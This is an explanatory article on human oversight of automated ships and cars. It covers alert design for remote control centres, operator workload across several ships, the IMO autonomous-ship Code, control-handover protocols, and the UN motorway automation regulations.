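The researchers tested the system with a model car in a laboratory and then with a full-size electric vehicle on a track, where they put a translucent bag over the camera. The monitor detected the obstacles and the covered lens. On the track, it requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact" as the vehicle approached an obstacle at between 5 and 20 metres per second. This is puzzling, because even with hard braking a vehicle needs about 1.6 metres to stop from the lower speed and 25 metres from the higher one. The researchers may mean that the vehicle stopped a metre short of the obstacle.

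The switching rules are also designed so that software can check every possible sequence of states, a technique called model checking. If delays in the sensors and the radio link are negligible, this can show that the van always remains in one of the four states, but not that the monitor will detect every obstacle or that the operator will choose the right state.

### One operator with several ships

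Several stationary vans can wait their turn for an operator, but moving ships may not be able to. Present-day centres mostly avoid this problem by giving each vessel its own operator, according to *Foundation models on the bridge*. US civil rules for small drones similarly bar one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), which describes these rules, also cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of various kinds and their workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

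A number of ships that is manageable on average can become unmanageable when two need help at once. Suppose an operator has six ships, and each needs ten minutes of help once a day, at a random time that does not depend on the others. The chance that a particular ship calls during a particular ten minutes is 10/1,440, or about 0.7%. While the operator is helping one ship, the chance that at least one of the other five calls is

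1 − (1 − 10/1,440)⁵ ≈ 3.4%

This sounds low, but the six ships have six incidents a day, so another ship will interrupt one of them about every five days. The same calculation for other numbers of ships gives:

| Ships per operator | Chance that another ship calls during a given incident | Average time between interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.7% | 72 days |
| 3 | 1.4% | 24 days |
| 6 | 3.4% | 5 days |
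| 12 | 7.4% | 1 day |

Interruptions increase faster than the number of ships, because each extra ship adds its own incidents, and these can interrupt the operator's work on the other ships. A ship that needs help while the operator is handling another may have to wait almost ten minutes, which is nearly all the time available in the head-on encounter between two 12-knot ships.

For a real fleet, 3.4% is far too low, because ships do not get into difficulty independently. Six ships in the same area may meet the same gale or fog bank within minutes of each other. Ships with the same software may be unable to handle the same unusual situation, and jamming of satellite navigation affects every ship in range. If one call in ten comes from a cause that makes all six ships call together, the chance of another call during a given incident rises to about 13%. When there is another call, the operator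 often has six ships to help instead of two, and at ten minutes each, the last one waits 50 minutes.

In the extreme case, the control centre loses its link to all six ships at once, and each ship must manage alone until the link returns. Porathe suggests keeping a copy of each ship's automation running ashore with the same data. If the link fails, the copy should make the same decisions as the ship for a while, and it can show the operator a simulation of what is probably happening. This could help the operator catch up after a short interruption, but the simulation soon becomes unreliable.

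When several alerts share a cause, one response can sometimes resolve them all. If fog covers all six ships, a single strategic instruction to slow down and keep farther from other traffic may resolve all six alerts in less time than one ship would normally take. For this to work, the alert system has to detect that the alerts have the same cause and present them together.

### Bringing in a second operator

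When ships need separate attention, someone else has to take some of them. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help for automated vehicles at road works, repeats a question from earlier research about how many extra operators a centre needs if one of N vehicles needs a takeover. The upper limit is N − 1, one for each remaining vehicle. The study also describes dividing the work among a coordinator, a driving operator and a system operator. A coordinator could assign incoming calls so that an operator handling an incident does not have to look for a free colleague.

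The automation can decide when a new call should go to someone else. It should do so if

T_DL < time until the first operator is free + T_MR

where T_DL belongs to the new alert. If the first operator will be busy for another eight minutes and then needs one minute to respond, an alert with a deadline of seven minutes should go to a colleague immediately. If the system lets it sound at the busy operator's desk for two minutes first, the colleague has only five minutes left. The time until the first operator is free is itself an estimate, so a cautious system would send the call to a colleague whenever the result was close.

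An operator who is already helping a ship should generally keep it and pass the others to a colleague, who would have to start from the beginning with the ship in trouble. But passing on five quiet ships also takes time, because the colleague needs at least a rough picture of each one. Operators could prepare for this by sharing ships from the start. If two operators have six ships each and never help each other, about 3.4% of calls come when the ship's operator is busy. If they share all 12 ships, only about 0.25% of calls come when both are busy, again assuming independent calls. However, each operator then has to be familiar with 12 ships, and sharing helps much less in a gale, when all 12 may call at once.

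### What IMO's Code asks for

IMO's Code for autonomous ships, which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted as resolution MSC.595(111), deals with most of these problems, but in general terms. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, and to their control centres, when the national authority responsible for the ship considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft.

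Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions mostly use the word "should". According to IMO's roadmap, the committee plans to set up work in December 2026 on an experience-building phase, in which governments can try out the Code. IMO will develop the binding version in 2028 and expects to adopt it by July 2030. Until then, the Code's legal weight depends largely on how national authorities use it when they approve and certify ships, as da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*.

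Chapter 13 of the Code's second part covers alerts. It adopts the basic principles of IMO's existing standard for ships' bridges and adds provisions for remote operation, including these:

- Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert.
- Each alert should tell the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose an action.
- An alert should ask for a response only at the workstation of the operator in charge of that task. Other workstations may display it for information.
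- A workstation with alerts from several ships should organise them by ship, and should let the operator delegate the alerts from selected ships to another workstation.
- When an "emergency alarm" sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.
- The system should also raise an alert when a ship enters a fallback state or is unable to reach one, and when the control centre itself has a power, communication or software failure.

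The first two provisions favour something like Porathe's display over a long list of separate faults. Organising alerts by ship makes delegation easier, but it can hide the most urgent alert. If the operator works through the ships in order, an alert with two minutes left on the sixth ship may wait behind several less urgent ones on the first. The chapter calls for a way to compare the urgency of competing alerts, but not for a single list in order of deadline. A workstation could let the operator view alerts either by ship or by deadline.

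The word "dedicated" implies that an operator handling an emergency should have no other ships. An operator with six ships would have to delegate the other five just as the emergency began, and the chapter does not specify how quickly a colleague must accept them. It also sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Other parts of the Code leave that limit largely to national authorities. Each ship needs its own document setting out minimum staffing, and a centre with several ships needs a watchkeeping plan that every authority concerned has approved. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may need to review its original assumptions.

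The chapter classifies abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as "alarms". This makes sense for a lost link, which needs immediate action, but less sense for a gale that six ships will not meet until tomorrow.

Under Section 8.7 of the Code, human oversight means that operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Taken strictly, this requirement would prevent one operator from supervising six moving ships, because an operator helping one ship is not prepared to take over another. It would also prevent a crew from sleeping while the ship sailed itself.

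A looser reading is that operators must be prepared to take over after they have had the "ample time" the same section calls for. This reading fits the rest of the Code better, since the rules on delegating alerts would have little purpose if each operator could have only one ship. But it makes safety depend on how much warning the operator receives. A national authority could make this reading precise by requiring T_DL to exceed T_MR for every ship, and by including in T_MR any time the ship may wait while the operator helps another.

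Da Luz describes the danger as a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to control it. A master whose ship's alert is waiting behind another ship's would be in that position. Da Luz recommends that the experience-building phase include competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the automation under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than a count of voyages without casualties, because they show when an operator could no longer take control.

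## Acknowledging an alert and transferring control

Even when an operator is free to help, the ship's automation must detect when it can stop steering. If it stops too early, nobody is in control, and if it stops too late, it may steer against the operator. A system can avoid both problems by treating the handover as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The seven states below are a working scheme and do not come from a standard.

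| State | What the operator does | What the system checks | Result of skipping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert raised | Notices the alert | The alert has reached the right workstation | Nobody knows there is a problem until the fallback starts |
| Silenced | Stops the sound for a short time | How long the sound has been off | None, because silencing is optional |
| Acknowledged | Shows that they have noticed this alert | Who responded, where and when | The system cannot tell a busy operator from an absent one |
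| Situation understood | Works out what is happening and what to do | Nothing directly, though it can test what the operator knows | The operator may take control and do the wrong thing |
| Control accepted | Signals that they are taking control | The signal is deliberate and comes from an authorised person | The automation may hand the ship to someone who only meant to stop a noise |
| Control confirmed | Sees or hears that they are about to have control | Commands from these controls reach the ship | The operator may move controls that have no effect |
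| Automation released | Steers or gives orders | The automation has stopped sending its own commands | Both may steer at once |

Control transfers only at the last state. Until then, the automation keeps steering, and the countdown continues whatever the operator has done. An operator who agrees with the automation's plan can leave it in control. If the situation then gets worse, the system should raise a new alert, because the operator acknowledged only the earlier condition.

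### What silencing and acknowledging change

IMO's bridge alert standard, MSC.302(87), has detailed rules for the first three states. Its "alarm" is closest to an emergency in the three-level scheme, and its "warning" to an alarm. An IMO alarm changes as follows:

| Event | Sound | Light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm begins | On | Flashing |
| Someone silences it | Off, but normally starts again if nobody acknowledges the alarm within 30 seconds | Flashing |
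| Someone acknowledges it | Off | Steady until the condition ends |
| The condition ends before anyone acknowledges it | Off | Usually flashes until someone acknowledges it |

Silencing therefore gives the crew half a minute of quiet to think or talk, but doesn't mean they have dealt with the alarm. The indication in the last row lets someone who was away find out that something happened. Equipment standards can make exceptions. For example, the light for an alert about a ship passing too close may go out once the danger has passed.

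The crew can silence every alert with one press at the central alert panel but must acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time. If the panel groups alerts of the same kind into one line, the crew can silence the group but normally cannot acknowledge it. These rules prevent someone from clearing a full screen with one press. They do not ensure that anyone reads the messages, and a crew can still acknowledge a long series of alarms without fixing the cause, as happened with the low-oil-level alarms on the Viking Sky.

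The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Bridge alert management* (2023), which explains how to test equipment against the standard, allows an operator to silence an alert any number of times unless the standard for a particular device forbids it. An operator could silence an alert every 30 seconds for ten minutes, and it would remain unacknowledged.

Where the crew can acknowledge an alert depends on its category:

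- Category A alerts, such as danger of collision or grounding, need a picture to make sense of them. The crew must acknowledge them at the equipment that shows it, such as the radar, and the sound comes only from there.
- Category B alerts need no more information than the central panel can show, so a single press there is enough.
- Category C alerts, such as some engine alerts, appear on the bridge for information. The bridge can silence them for a while, but only the responsible workplace, such as the engine room, can acknowledge them.

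The rule for category A is the closest the standard comes to checking that the operator understands. Operators must be in front of the right information to acknowledge the alert, although they may not look at it. The UK agency's tests include trying to acknowledge a category A alert remotely. Under a similar rule in IMO's Code for autonomous ships, operators should acknowledge alarms about dangerous vessels at the station that provides collision avoidance. Category C is harder to apply to a ship with nobody in the engine room. Someone ashore has to take over the engine room's role, or the alert will keep returning with nobody able to acknowledge it.

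### When nobody acknowledges a warning

The crew can easily miss the brief sound of an IMO warning. If nobody acknowledges the warning within a set time, it must either repeat or become an alarm. The standards for particular devices may require it to become an alarm. The set time can be at most five minutes, and some equipment lets the crew choose it within that limit. IMO cautions need no acknowledgement and disappear when the condition that caused them ends.

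Five minutes can be too long. To leave an operator enough time after the upgrade, it has to come no later than

T_DL − T_MR

after the first warning. In the head-on encounter with a T_DL of 10 minutes, an operator who needs one minute could still respond to an upgrade at nine minutes. If both ships were doing 20 knots, T_DL would be four minutes, and the upgrade would have to come within three. A timer set to five minutes would expire after the deadline. Equipment that only repeats the warning could reach the deadline without ever raising an alarm, even in the slower encounter.

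The timer also applies only to unacknowledged warnings. Once someone presses the button, the general rules provide no further timer to check whether anyone has acted. On a bridge, the officer who pressed it will probably remember the alert, but an operator with six ships may not. A remote operations centre could add a second timer that starts at the acknowledgement and raises the alert again if the condition is still there and the deadline is approaching.

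The standard has an alert state called "responsibility transferred", which the UK agency includes in its list. It means that another piece of equipment has taken over presenting the alert. It does not mean that a person has accepted responsibility for the ship, though a remote operator who saw the phrase on a screen could easily read it that way.

If the central panel loses contact with a piece of equipment, it shows a warning and removes that equipment's alerts from the active list until contact returns. This works on a ship's bridge because the equipment can still sound its own alerts a few metres away. An operator in a centre ashore who lost contact with a ship might see its alerts vanish and hear nothing from the ship. Leaving the last known alerts on the screen, marked as out of date, would be safer.

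### How pilots exchange control

Two pilots who can both reach an aircraft's controls have the same problem as an operator and an automated ship. FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to poor communication or misunderstandings about who was flying, particularly between students and instructors. It recommends that they exchange control in three steps:

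1. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls."
2. The student says, "I have the flight controls."
3. The instructor says again, "You have the flight controls."

After the first step, the instructor does not know whether the student has heard. The student's reply confirms this, but the student does not yet know whether the instructor heard it. An instructor who missed it would keep flying, and the two might push the controls in different directions. From the third step, the student learns that the instructor has heard and is letting go. Repeating almost the same words also makes mistakes easier to notice, because a student who said only "OK" might be answering something else.

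The FAA also recommends checking visually that the other person has the controls. When handing control back, the student should keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." This causes a brief overlap but prevents a gap in which nobody is flying. Aviation Safety magazine describes the danger of a longer overlap, in which pilots fight each other's inputs at a critical stage of flight.

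An automated ship can follow the same sequence. The takeover request comes first, the operator accepts by pressing the button on the joystick, and the ship then confirms, for example with a voice message giving the ship's name and who has control. Without that confirmation, an operator ashore would not know whether the button press had reached the ship. Instead of looking at another pilot's hands, the operator can give a small command and see whether the ship responds.

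The comparison is limited because an instructor who hears a hesitant reply can keep the controls, whereas a button press doesn't show whether the operator is confused or confident.

### Passing command to, within and between remote centres

IMO's Code has separate rules for who is responsible for a ship and for where people operate it from. Section 14.2 of its second part covers responsibility. Several masters may be responsible during a voyage, but only one at a time. Command may pass to a remote centre, to another person within it, or from one centre to another. In each case, the new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness. They should also be "fully familiar" with the ship and any centre involved before taking responsibility. Remote operators who take over a watch should have the same preparation.

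The master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. If a crew takes a ship out of port and then goes home by boat, command could therefore pass ashore only after the last person has left the ship.

The rules on operation are in Section 18.2.5 of the third part. To transfer operation safely, the ship and the centres involved should meet these conditions:

- They can transfer and synchronise all the necessary information.
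- Only one location can exercise control at a time.
- Both the centre and the ship clearly show which location that is.
- The ship does not lose control during the transfer.
- The transfer also works during a failure or emergency at the centre.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with the rule on familiarity. If a centre has a fire, another may need to take over its ships within minutes, but a new master can hardly become fully familiar with six ships in that time. Each ship's certificate comes with a record of the centres approved for it, so a company could prepare by choosing a backup from that list and keeping that centre's masters familiar with the ships.

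Sometimes the centre giving up control cannot take part in the exchange. If attackers have broken into its systems, the Code calls for a separate way to shut down its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, or another available location can take control. Requiring the compromised centre to confirm the transfer would let the attackers block it.

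Even when both centres are working properly, they cannot simply copy the pilots' exchange over a radio link, because messages can get lost. Whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived, and adding another confirmation only moves the problem to that confirmation. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. A good way around it is to have the ship's own computer record which centre has control. The computer accepts commands from only one centre at a time and reports to both which one that is. A lost report might leave a centre unsure whether it has control, but it could not put two centres in control. During the handover, the automation can steer until the new centre's first valid command arrives.

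None of these rules specifies how many minutes a new master needs, or how to establish that the master is ready. Da Luz suggests testing transfers between centres during the Code's experience-building phase. He also argues that human oversight requires more than a person who "merely receives or confirms a system output".

### Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

Besides registering a button press, a car can monitor where the driver is looking and whether the driver is holding the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who pass the gaze and wheel checks will act when they have to.

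The researchers recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself around a test track behind another car, at up to 70 km/h. The researchers asked them to supervise the car and told them they could steer or brake at any time. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

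In the first experiment, with 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. In the other two, with 76 drivers, it neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, even though all of them received reminders if they looked away for too long. Most had also received detailed training, which explained that the car would not detect some objects in the road.

| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
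| --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions, reminders to look ahead | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Detailed training, reminders to look ahead | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Detailed training, reminders to look ahead and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance. The reminders got drivers to look ahead and hold the wheel, as intended. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel before the collision.

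Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the same 76 drivers' actions. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, then disappeared behind the car in front. Afterwards, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. High- and low-trust drivers had shown surprise at about the same time, between seven and eight seconds before reaching it. But the low-trust drivers typically started to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 crashes were among the 46 high-trust drivers. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

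Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the obstacle but thought the car would avoid it. About 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object and probably understood what it was, but wrongly projected what the car would do next. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have influenced their expectations more than the training did.

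This explanation fits the timing well, but the trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear because drivers gave them after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. Some drivers may also have been willing to hit a rubbish bag on a closed track with researchers in the back seat. A few said that hitting it probably would not have been dangerous, so the crash rate on a real road could be lower.

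The car also never asked anyone to take over. A clear request might have corrected the drivers' expectations, and Pipkorn and colleagues predict that a prompt would make them respond earlier. An experiment by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA is consistent with this prediction. According to DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, 40 participants took over too late or not at all when they had no clear instruction to do so. With one, participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average.

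Victor and colleagues' result therefore shows that a driver can look attentive while still waiting for the automation to act, not that people ignore takeover requests. A ship's operator who has just acknowledged an alert could be doing the same. An alert that reads "Vessel ahead" leaves it unclear who will deal with the vessel, whereas "Vessel ahead: you must choose a course within four minutes" makes clear that the operator must.

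### Stronger checks and the seconds they cost

A check is useful only if people who are ready are more likely to pass it than people who are not. Suppose 100 operators respond to an alert and 80 of them are ready to take over. All 100 can press a button, so pressing it doesn't distinguish the ready operators from the others. If the system instead asks a question with four possible answers, and 95% of the ready operators get it right while the 20 unready operators guess, 76 ready operators and 5 unready ones would pass. About 94% of those who pass would then be ready, up from 80%, but four ready operators would fail.

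The system can require a deliberate control input before it hands over control. For example, the operator might have to hold down the joystick button while moving the stick to match the ship's present heading command. This shows that the operator means to take over and has working controls, but not that they know where to steer. It also prevents a jolt when control passes. The movement must differ from anything the operator does for other reasons. Tesla's Autopilot, for instance, checks attention by having drivers prove that their hands are on the wheel. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a driver describes how hard it can be to do this without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

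*Asking about the situation.* The system could ask the operator which vessel is the most urgent problem, or on which side it will pass. Politis, Langdon and colleagues, in *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control*, evaluated four designs in which a car and its driver talk during the handover to improve the driver's situation awareness. A question can direct operators' attention to the right fact as well as test whether they know it. It works badly if the answer is already on the screen, because the operator can copy it without thinking.

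Requiring a correct answer before the operator can take control also assumes that the automation has the right answer. If it has misidentified a tug and its tow as two separate vessels, it will mark a correct answer as wrong and lock out an operator who has understood the danger. When the answers differ, the system should therefore show both interpretations side by side and never prevent a takeover.

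The operator and the automation could both steer for a trial period, with the automation giving up its share as the operator's commands become steadier. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether this avoids the pitfalls of automation better than passing control back and forth. One argument for sharing control is that steering keeps people engaged. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later when the car was driving than when they drove themselves.

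On a ship, sharing control would break Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule that only one party is in control at a time. A trial could avoid this by sending the operator's commands to a simulation while the automation keeps steering the real ship. The system would release control once the simulated ship had stayed on a safe course for long enough. However, the trial would again assess the operator using the system's own model of the situation.

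The times in this table are rough estimates, based mostly on the driving experiments. The last column leaves out the time an operator needs anyway to understand the situation.

| Check | What passing it shows | Likely time after the alert | Time the check adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressing a button | Someone has noticed | 1 to 2 s | Almost none |
| Eyes and hands in position | Someone is able to act | About 5 s | Almost none |
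| Deliberate control input | Someone means to take over | 5 to 7 s | 1 to 2 s |
| Answering a question | The operator knows at least one important fact | 10 to 25 s | 3 to 5 s |
| Trial period | The operator can steer safely | 40 s or more | 35 to 40 s |

The estimated time for a question is the time people needed to take in the surrounding traffic, plus a few seconds to answer. The trial has to last as long as drivers took to steer steadily, because a shorter one would probably fail many people who were about to become steady.

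If a check adds c seconds, the system can afford it only when

T_DL > T_MR + c

In the head-on encounter with 10 minutes available, an operator who needs one minute could complete any of these checks. A driver with 10 seconds has time for a control input but perhaps not for a question. Pipkorn found in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* that taking over is already a sequence of looking at the instruments, grasping the wheel, moving a foot to the pedal and switching off the automation. Cars may eventually combine several kinds of sensor data to estimate readiness without asking the driver for anything, an approach that *When Context Dominates* (2026) examines. Such estimates would take no extra time, but they would have to detect a driver's wrong expectations as well as distraction.

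For ships, asking the operator a question seems the most worthwhile check when the deadline is minutes away. It takes a few seconds and tests whether the operator understands the automation, which can't be judged from their eyes and hands. A good question would ask what the automation is going to do next, since that is what the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments got wrong.

### Whether to require acknowledgement in an emergency

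Requiring the operator to acknowledge an emergency before taking control has some advantages. In a centre with six ships, the operator may reach for the joystick while it is still connected to the wrong ship. An acknowledgement that names the ship would catch this mistake. It also signals to the automation that the operator is about to take control, which prevents conflicting manoeuvres, such as the operator turning to port as the fallback turns to starboard.

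Experiments with remotely operated robots suggest that an operator and the software can come into conflict over who has control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let both the operator and the software switch between manual and autonomous driving. In simulation, this improved navigation and reduced the operator's workload compared with letting only the operator switch. In a test on a real robot, the operator and the software came into conflict.

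Requiring operators to press a button before they can take control loses time, and how much this matters depends on the vehicle. In two seconds, a ship at 12 knots travels about 12 metres, while a car at 100 km/h travels 56. For most ships, the delay is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that an operator who already knows what to do must first find the right button or go to the right workstation. If the button fails or the operator forgets it, they have no control and can't prevent an accident they could otherwise have prevented.

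Pilots' rules favour taking control before the other person acknowledges it. The FAA says an instructor who needs to take over should take the controls and calmly announce it, without waiting for the student to agree. The student should let go, because an anxious student can be strong enough to fight the instructor for control. IMO's Code similarly calls for an override that is simple, independent of the system it controls, and able to take effect immediately. That last condition would be hard to meet if acknowledgement were compulsory.

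It is better to ask for an acknowledgement without making control depend on it. If the operator presses the joystick button, the system can count that as acknowledging the emergency, stop the sound and say the ship's name aloud. An operator who has taken control of the wrong ship will find out within a second or two and can release it.

An acknowledgement with no command after it should not delay the fallback, because the operator may have pressed the button and then frozen. If no acknowledgement comes, the system should call someone else. Under the Code, for example, if nobody acknowledges the first fire alarm, a second one sounds at the control stations and throughout the ship.

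## What happens when the operator does not respond

If the operator does not respond to a takeover request, the automation can repeat it more forcefully, alert someone else or start its fallback. A car usually has nobody else to alert, so road vehicles have the most precise rules on how long to repeat the request and when to start the fallback.

### A motorway car, second by second

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. The maximum speed it allows has risen from 60 km/h in the first version to 130 km/h in the current one. The automation does all the driving while it is on, so the driver may be using the car's screen for something else. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

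The car must keep checking that a driver is present and able to respond to a takeover request. It issues a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the past 30 seconds, it immediately gives a distinctive warning. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

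The request then goes through these stages. The distances assume that the car holds 130 km/h until it brakes.

| Time since the request began | What happens | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its screen stops showing anything unrelated to driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The signal becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
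| 10 s at the earliest | The fallback starts. The hazard lights come on and the signal changes again, for example to flashing red | 361 m |
| Normally 13 s at the earliest | The car may begin a lane change towards a safer place to stop | 451 m |
| About 19 s | The car stands still, if it has braked in its own lane at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

Until the fallback starts, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. During the fallback, the car should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. The driver can still take over during this time. After the car has stopped, the automation switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the driver must restart the car before using the automation again.

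The regulation sets ten seconds as a minimum and gives no maximum. By the earlier estimate, slightly more than 1 in 100 older drivers who had been reading would still miss a ten-second deadline, and their response would overlap with the fallback.

A driver who falls asleep can go unnoticed for much longer than ten seconds. If the last signs of availability came just before the driver dozed off, the car may take 30 seconds to give its first warning and another 15 to issue the takeover request. Even if the fallback starts at the earliest permitted moment, 10 seconds later, 55 seconds have passed and the car has covered 2 kilometres. It needs about 9 more seconds to stop. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay does harm only if the car meets something it cannot handle in the meantime.

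### Ten seconds the road may not offer

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the whole fallback to finish first. At speed v and braking rate a, the car must issue the request at a distance of at least

d = 10v + v²/(2a)

before the event. At 130 km/h this is 524 metres with braking at 4 m/s², and 687 metres with gentler braking at 2 m/s². The response deadline therefore depends on the fallback as well as on the hazard, because a slower fallback has to start sooner.

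For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. That may leave far less than ten seconds. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. The regulation therefore requires the automation to brake for obstacles itself. Braking at 5 m/s², the car stops in 130 metres, so it has about half a second before it must start braking. If avoiding a collision requires harder braking, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre, which may include swerving.

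The driver is therefore needed mainly for what comes after the immediate danger, such as steering through roadworks or continuing in heavy rain. This division of work is sensible because few people who have been reading could do anything useful in half a second. It also means the ten seconds are safe only if the car can manage without the driver for that long.

These handover times have been stable. Between 2023 and 2025, governments adopted four supplements on topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page from a site that tracks vehicle rules, mentions no change to the handover times in any of them. Proposals from 2026 concern incident reports and approval in several countries.

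### Which inputs count as taking over

United Nations Regulation 157 accepts only certain actions as a takeover, so that a driver who bumps the wheel while reaching for a phone does not end up in control of a car at 130 km/h.

| What the driver does after a request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Holds the wheel and steers with enough force for long enough | The automation switches off |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the car, or accelerates | The automation switches off |
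| Uses the dedicated off switch while in control of the steering | The automation switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road or the mirrors | The automation switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel but looks elsewhere | The automation stays on and the request continues |
| Presses a pedal without holding the wheel | The speed may change, but the automation keeps steering |

The force needed to take over in the first row depends partly on whether the driver is attentive. A driver looking at the road can take over with a lighter movement than one looking at a phone. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. If no takeover request is under way, pressing a pedal or using the indicator can trigger one, since either may mean the driver wants to do something.

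When the automation switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a simpler system that also steers or controls the speed, because the driver might think the car was still driving itself. Steering help may continue only if it fades out as the driver gets used to steering again. Emergency braking stays available.

Drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment passed similar checks of gaze and grip but still waited for the car to act. Regulation 157 reduces this danger by requiring the car to issue a takeover request, which the car in that experiment never did.

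The regulation also lets the automation keep control when the driver tries to take over. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger of collision has passed. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision. IMO's Code for autonomous ships, by contrast, calls for an override that takes effect immediately. The difference is reasonable if the car's system has assessed the danger correctly, because a startled driver can swerve into the next lane within a second, while a large ship responds slowly enough for an operator to correct a bad command. But if the system has wrongly classified a shadow as an obstacle, the driver has to wait for the manoeuvre to end.

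### When a failure removes the waiting time

If a car has a severe failure, the fallback may start at once instead of waiting ten seconds, and it may brake harder than 4 m/s². The failure can be in the automation, such as a faulty electronic control unit, or in the car itself, such as a loss of power, faulty brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they will treat as severe. A single failed sensor does not count unless something else also makes driving unsafe. If only the sensor has failed, the car issues a takeover request immediately, and the driver still gets at least ten seconds to respond.

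The exception exists because a damaged system may be able to perform the fallback now but not ten seconds later. This is also the hardest handover for the driver, because a fault such as brake failure affects manual driving too. Someone who has been out of the loop may receive a car that is harder to drive than usual, with no time to prepare. Under the regulation, the automation should still aim to make a safe transfer possible. In practice, the driver and the fallback work in parallel, and whichever is able to act first does so.

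### Cars whose driver never stopped being responsible

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), written by a forum that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts, covers cars that steer and control their speed but leave responsibility with the driver. The driver must supervise the car continuously and be able to intervene at any time, so T_MR has to be close to zero.

A request in a Regulation 157 car means that the driver must take over the driving, while the escalating warnings in a Regulation 171 car mean that the driver must put their hands back on the wheel or look at the road. Once the driver resumes supervision, the Regulation 171 car keeps steering. If the driver ignores all the warnings, the car treats the driver as unavailable and brings itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can suggest or start lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency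 lane to make this stop.

The two regulations differ just as much when the automation reaches its limits. A Regulation 171 car must notify the driver in good time when it detects that it is approaching a limit. When it detects that it has passed one, it notifies the driver immediately and withdraws its help in a controllable way, without the ten seconds of continued driving. If the car cannot detect some limits, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not make the car unsafe, largely because the driver is supposed to be watching.

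That assumption has become harder to defend as governments have extended what the cars may do.

- The first series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, provides for cars that start manoeuvres by themselves and for cars that skip requests to hold the wheel.
- A supplement from 2025 gives guidance on how approval authorities can share information about incidents, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records.
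- A second series would extend manoeuvres that the car starts by itself beyond motorways, and also to periods when the driver's hands may be off the wheel. It would strengthen driver monitoring as well. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June.
- Another proposal, from April 2026, would let cars withhold requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

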